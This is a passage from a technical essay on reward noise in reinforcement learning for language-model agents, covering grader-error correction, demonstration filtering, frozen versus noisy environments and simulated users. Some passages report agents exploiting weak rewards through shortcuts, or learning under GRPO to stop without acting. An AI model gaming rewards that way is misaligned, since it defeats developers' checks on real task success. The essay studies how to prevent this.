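so a small step towards imitating the winners follows the ordinary policy gradient. Lucky rollouts still add noise, but behavior that succeeds more often appears more often among the winners. The gambling example lacks this protection, because selecting for a return of 1 treats a return of 0 and a ruinous loss alike.

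Developers of language models still keep only successful attempts when they prepare demonstrations. For iCoder, Yang and colleagues chose tasks that the starting model failed in all four attempts and a stronger model solved at least once in four. They kept one passing solution per task, 28,952 in total. When tasks are very hard, passing solutions are more likely to be grading errors. If the stronger model solves a task 2% of the time and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect solutions, about a third of the passing solutions are wrong. At a 50% success rate, only about 1% are. iCoder's requirement of an explicit pass therefore matters more for demonstrations than for ordinary grading.

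Besides checking whether tests pass, the KAT-Coder team scores how the agent explored the code, checked its work and recovered from errors, and it removes or down-weights successes that came from shortcuts. The team also makes use of some failures by giving the agent hints about what to inspect. These hints raised the pass rate on previously unsolved tasks to roughly 20%, and the team then generated new versions of the successful rollouts without the hints. Scoring the process could also catch successes that came from a lucky environment, if the rollout's record contains evidence of the luck.

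### Correcting rewards for a grader's known errors

If a developer knows how often a grader is wrong, it can correct the rewards instead of discarding rollouts. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for agents that operate a desktop computer. A vision-language model reads the task and the final screenshot and decides whether the agent succeeded. Its verdict $\tilde r$ is 1 or 0, and the corrected reward is

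$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \delta_{FP}}{1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}}.$$

The formula reverses the effect of the errors on the average reward, so that a correct result averages 1 and a wrong one 0.

On Linux, the grader was right in only 61% of 840 test runs with known outcomes. It rejected 52% of the successful runs and accepted 25% of the failed ones. The denominator is therefore about 0.23, and the corrected reward is +3.30 for an accepted run and −1.12 for a rejected one. A successful run then earns an average of 0.48 × 3.30 − 0.52 × 1.12 = 1, and a failed run averages 0.

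Sumyk and Kosovan trained the agents with PPO. The table shows success rates in percent for agents trained separately on each operating system.

| Reward | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Raw verdicts improved results on OSWorld by 13.5 points according to the paper's figures, although the paper concludes that they slightly worsened them. The improvement fits the earlier result that, when the denominator is positive, constant error rates only shorten the average gradient. The denominator was positive here even for a very poor grader.

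For the same reason, the correction does little for a group-relative trainer. It subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another. GRPO's advantages stay the same, because subtracting the group mean cancels the first constant and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the second. If advantages are only mean-centered, the correction multiplies every update by the same number, about 4.4 on Linux, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate. The correction can make a difference within a group only if the rollouts have graders with different error rates.

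The correction improved results by 5.1 points on average over raw verdicts, but these agents also had constant error rates, so removing a bias in direction can't explain the gain. The larger rewards may have suited PPO's settings better. Discounting could also have contributed, because the trainer shrinks the final reward more in longer episodes. The −1.12 penalty for a rejected run therefore shrinks as the run gets longer, while a raw reward of zero stays zero. A comparison with raw verdicts at a higher learning rate would help separate these explanations.

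The formula corrects rewards on average, but individual rewards can still be wrong. On Linux, half of the successful runs still get a reward of −1.12, and reward variance is about 20 times as large as before. The formula also needs accurate error rates, and Sumyk and Kosovan warn that these may change as the agent improves and reaches screens that were rare in the test runs.

It also fails when the error rate depends on the agent's behavior. In the earlier example, 80% of long answers were correct, but the grader rejected one in ten of the correct ones, so their measured success rate was 72%, below the 75% for short answers. Applying the same correction to all answers leaves short answers ahead. Correcting long answers separately would recover the 80% rate (72% divided by 0.9), but the developer would first have to know that length affects the errors and have reliably graded examples of both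 long and short answers.

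## How much randomness to leave in the training environment

Repairing, retrying and discarding all deal with chance events after they happen, but a developer can also decide beforehand which ones the environment should produce. Grading errors are never worth keeping, because they teach the agent nothing about its work. However, the agent will meet tool faults and unpredictable users after deployment. Removing them from training makes rollouts easier to compare, but gives the agent no practice in handling them.

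### Training on a frozen copy

*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia et al., 2026) removed the environment's randomness completely. Its agents read lab values from medical records and place orders according to fixed clinical rules. The environment is a snapshot of a records server with about 100 real, anonymized patients. It keeps no state and always returns the same response to the same query. The luck share is zero, so any difference in reward between siblings comes from what the model wrote.

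Even with frozen data, a grader's result can depend on when it runs. One grader in the original benchmark used the current date to check whether a patient needed a follow-up scan, and it graded 4 of 30 tasks incorrectly when run in 2025 or 2026. Siblings that ran on the same day would all have had this error, so comparing them could not have revealed it. Mantravadi and colleagues fixed the clock at a date in November 2023.

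A deterministic environment doesn't guarantee useful rewards either. In the uncorrected benchmark, an agent that stopped immediately without calling a tool passed 41.7% of tasks. Within 200 steps, GRPO produced an agent that failed every task requiring an order. Rebalancing the tasks cut the pass rate for stopping immediately to 8.9%, but in about a fifth of the groups every rollout still received the same reward. Training raised success only from 16.6% to 18.2%, mainly because there were many types of task that the 8-billion-parameter model never solved.

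An agent trained on this snapshot never encounters a timeout, a rate limit or a stale record, so it may handle them poorly later. In Sakib's experiments, agents trained without faults did worse under faults than agents trained with them.

### Adding noise on purpose

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a method called NoisyAgent. A language model rewrites the simulated user's instructions so that the user is ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. It also alters some tool results during the rollout, introducing errors, truncated output, false information or clutter. The user's underlying goal stays the same, and the noise should leave every task solvable.

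Each group has a clean part and a noisy part, and the trainer standardizes rewards within each part:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R_{\text{part}}}{s_{\text{part}}}$$

This is blocking, and it follows the rule for baselines because the trainer assigns rollouts to the two parts before they start. But it doesn't remove luck within the noisy part, because tool errors occur at random in each rollout and the paper describes no way to give noisy siblings the same errors. If the noisy part were an even mix of mild and harsh schedules, as in the running example, its luck share would still be 0.375.

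Training begins with clean rollouts only. Whenever the success rate under noise comes within five percentage points of the clean rate, the trainer makes the noise harder and adds more noisy rollouts, up to half of each group. The groups are large (64 rollouts per task according to the main text, 32 according to the appendix), so the clean and noisy rollouts each still have a fairly precise mean.

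The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over six domains, including retail, airlines and food delivery. NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| | GSPO, clean | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| | NoisyAgent | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | None | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| | GSPO, clean | 27.5 | 35.9 |
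| | NoisyAgent | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Adding noise to training helped most when the test was noisy too, raising scores by 3.8 and 4.7 points. Some of the same researchers built the noisy test, and like the training, it combines user noise with tool noise, so it doesn't show how the agents would cope with unfamiliar faults. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

The amount of noise in training made a large difference. In the food delivery domain, the smaller model scored 21.5% on the noisy test with the full method, 16.0% after training without noise, and 13.3% after training with noise in every rollout, barely above the untrained model's 11.8%. The version with noise in every rollout removed both the clean rollouts and the separate comparison, so it's unclear from this experiment which of them the agent needed.

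NoisyAgent also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks, 11.4 per episode versus 13.7 for GSPO. Chen and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency. Faults that penalize every call would also lower the number, as they did for the thorough and hasty strategies. However, the agent also succeeded more often with working tools, so there is no sign that it gave up useful calls.

### Users whose replies arrive incomplete

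*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found no such benefit. The researchers trained agents with simulated users that state everything clearly. Before a reply reaches the agent, the software replaces each sentence, with a fixed probability, by a marker meaning that it was inaudible. The simulated user still has all its information and isn't told what the agent missed.

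The experiments used GRPO with groups of eight on retail support and booking tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, and "incomplete" means each sentence had a 40% chance of being left out.

| Task and model size | Training replies | Test, complete | Test, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 4 billion | Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 |
| | Incomplete | 47.1 | 39.2 |
| Retail, 2 billion | Complete | 40.2 | 33.3 |
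| | Incomplete | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| Booking, 4 billion | Complete | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| | Incomplete | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Booking, 2 billion | Complete | 74.9 | 63.7 |
| | Incomplete | 71.2 | 62.1 |

Training with incomplete replies changed success on the incomplete-reply test by between −2.0 and +5.6 points. Three booking runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points, so any of these changes could be run-to-run variation. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or gradually increasing the gaps, didn't clearly help either.

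The gaps were partly paired. A hash of the task, turn number and sentence number determined which sentences went missing, so siblings lost sentences at the same positions, and so did later rollouts of the same task. But the simulated user couldn't be seeded, so siblings received different replies and could lose different information. The second sentence of the third reply might contain an order number in one rollout and a thank-you in another. This mismatch is a familiar weakness of event keys that contain a position.

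### Why the two results may differ

Bao and colleagues point out that their gaps remove information on which the reward depends. An agent can retry a failed call, but it can't use an order number it never received unless it asks for the number again. When a gap removed an identifier in the retail tasks, the trained agent asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of these gaps eventually closed. Lost identifiers explained only about one of the 12.7 points that the larger model lost, so more practice at asking could have added little.

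NoisyAgent combined unclear users with faulty tools and never tested them separately. Its gains may come entirely from the faulty tools, because a policy can learn to retry and check again. Its result may also conflict less with the incomplete-reply study than it seems to, because gains of four or five points would be hard to detect in that study.

The quality of the comparison may also matter. Bao and colleagues' second method, STAGPO, has the agent write down before each action what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The trainer then compares turns from different rollouts whose notes describe the same situation. When trained on incomplete booking replies, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 76.8% on the incomplete test with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. A GRPO model that started from the same demonstrations as STAGPO and also wrote notes scored only 60.1%, so the gain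 came from the comparison rather than the notes.

STAGPO agents reached most of their final performance without incomplete replies in training. Training on incomplete replies instead of complete ones raised scores on the same test from 72.9% to 76.8% with the smaller model and from 80.8% to 81.5% with the larger one. In the booking tasks, STAGPO also gives credit to the tokens that describe the situation. Those tokens determine their own comparison group, which breaks the rule that a baseline can't depend on the tokens being credited. The retail version credits only the action.

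### Why a simulated user can't be replayed

Tool faults can be shared because a simulator can draw them before the rollout begins. A user's next message depends on what the agent has just written. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write it as

$$x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t),$$

where c is the task context, $H_t$ the conversation so far and $y_t$ the agent's latest reply. Siblings usually diverge at their first reply. If the trainer replayed one rollout's user messages in another, the user would answer questions that the agent had never asked. A trainer can still share some of what shapes the conversation.

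| Shared within the group | What stays random |
|---|---|
| Persona, goal and hidden facts | When and how the user reveals them |
| Opening message and starting files | Everything after the agent's first reply |
| Seed for the user's token sampling | Replies to differently worded messages |
| Cached tool responses | Requests that no sibling has made before |
| Time of the run | Faults that hit a single request |

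*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses a shared starting point for testing. Two replays have the same source session, opening message, initial files and choice of agent, but each has its own workspace and its conversation develops freely. In Qian and colleagues' rule-based environments, a trainer could share the whole task state across the rollouts in a group.

To see how much partial sharing helps, write $\omega_s$ for the part of the schedule that siblings share. Their rewards then have a covariance equal to the variance of the mean reward across values of $\omega_s$, which gives

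$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i - R_j) = 2\Big(\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega_s]\big)\Big).$$

Suppose an agent succeeds with 70% of patient users and 50% of impatient ones, and both are equally common. The reward variance between personas is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.24, so using the same persona for every rollout in a group removes only about 4% of the noise in reward differences. Much of the user's randomness can remain, since *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) warns that one persona profile can produce radically different behavior from sample to sample.

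Sharing a sampling seed across rollouts makes the simulated user give the same reply to the same conversation, at least in principle. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses one seed for both the agent and the user. This works for reproducible tests, but in training the agent's seed must differ between rollouts in the same group, or they may all produce the same text. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same output. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0, before the simulated user had intervened.

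An agent can prevent some user errors, so not all of them are luck. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of workflows with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that repeated the details of each attempt. A trainer that discards conversations containing user errors would remove the credit for preventing them. Restating details may help real users too, or it may only make up for the simulator's poor memory. With a simulator that tracked its own history, the assistant's style mattered much less, and the standard deviation across five styles fell from 12.4 to 2.0 points.

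### How much a simulated user adds to the noise

No published study appears to have measured how much of the reward variance within a training group comes from the simulated user. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) repeated the same instructions and found that the longest and shortest conversations for a task usually differed by one to three user turns, but the agent's own choices contribute to that gap. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark, raised the simulated user's temperature from 0 to 1. The pass rate rose only from 71.6% to 73.0% overall, but by 15 points in one domain. Such averages can stay the same while individual outcomes vary widely.

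Jain and Sandhu found that users departed from their goal in about 5.1% of conversations, and that the pass rate in those conversations was 51.5 points lower. If these departures were pure chance, they would contribute a variance of 0.051 × 0.949 × 0.515² ≈ 0.013, or about 6% of the total variance at a pass rate of 72%. This estimate is rough because it mixes tasks and simulators, and some users may have strayed because the agent was already failing. The most common user error, revealing information too early, lowered the pass rate by only 4 points.

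Branching conversations would give a better measurement. Bao and colleagues copied 150 booking conversations at a point where a gap seemed to have removed something important, then continued each copy several times. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points on average. To isolate the user's randomness, one could sample several user replies at the same point and continue the conversation several times from each. This design has the same structure as Sakib's table of schedules and samples, with user replies in place of schedules.

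### Live search and remote services

A cache can make live search more comparable across sibling rollouts by storing each response and returning it to any sibling that sends the same request. It has to store failures too. Otherwise, the first rollout to send a request bears the risk of a fault, while slower siblings get the saved page. Rewards would then depend on speed, which the policy can influence. A cache also can't match two queries with the same meaning but different wording.

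Running sibling rollouts at the same time exposes them to the same outages and page versions, but they may then share one request quota. One rollout's calls can then cause another to fail, so its siblings' average reward is no longer an independent baseline. Separate quotas would prevent this. Some developers avoid live services during training. Of Qian and colleagues' eight environments, the one that retrieves information online has 125 test tasks but no training tasks.

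### Variety across groups and within them

The case for randomness is that an agent needs experience of many conditions, which it can get from variety *across* groups. Variety *within* a group makes its rollouts harder to compare. A developer can set the amount of each separately.

| Design | Conditions within a group | Conditions when the task returns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen clinical records | Identical | Identical |
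| Incomplete replies | Same gaps, different replies | Same gaps |
| Paired rollouts | Same schedule | New schedule |
| NoisyAgent | Clean and noisy parts, separate faults | New faults, often harder |
| Independent rollouts | Separate schedules | New schedules |

Pairing reduces the variety of schedules in each batch, but much less over a whole run. If 1% of schedules contain a rare fault, about 24 of Sakib's 2,400 paired groups would include it. A fixed set of 30 schedules, reused throughout training, would have only a 26% chance of containing the fault, and the policy could also overfit to those schedules.

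Some evidence suggests that variety across episodes helps. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), simulated agents playing hide-and-seek developed up to six stages of strategy. With randomly placed walls, they reached all six, even when the number of boxes was fixed. Without walls, they reached four or two, but removing the walls also left the agents with fewer things to use, so randomness may not explain the whole difference.

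For simulated users, realism may matter more than variety alone. One experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* drew the simulated user's persona at random from a pool. The resulting assistant won 51.0% of comparisons (±2.8) against one trained without personas, so the variety had no clear effect. Training an assistant with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages did help. In a study with 283 people, that assistant won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while one trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 50.6%. Role-playing models are also too easy to work with. Phan and colleagues report that the same agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4–84.4% of users played by leading commercial models.

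Paired groups also let a developer give the agent extra practice with rare conditions without changing the objective. Suppose harsh conditions occur in 10% of deployed sessions, but the trainer assigns them to half of the groups. It can then multiply each group's update by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w_{\text{mild}} = \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.8 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{harsh}} = \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.2$$

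With mean-centered advantages, the average update then points in the direction that increases the success rate in deployment, and each batch contains more examples of handling harsh conditions. Because harsh conditions have a small weight, improving performance under them won't reduce performance under mild conditions by much. A developer who wants an agent more robust than one optimized for average deployment performance can raise the weight on harsh conditions, while still giving every rollout in a group the same conditions.
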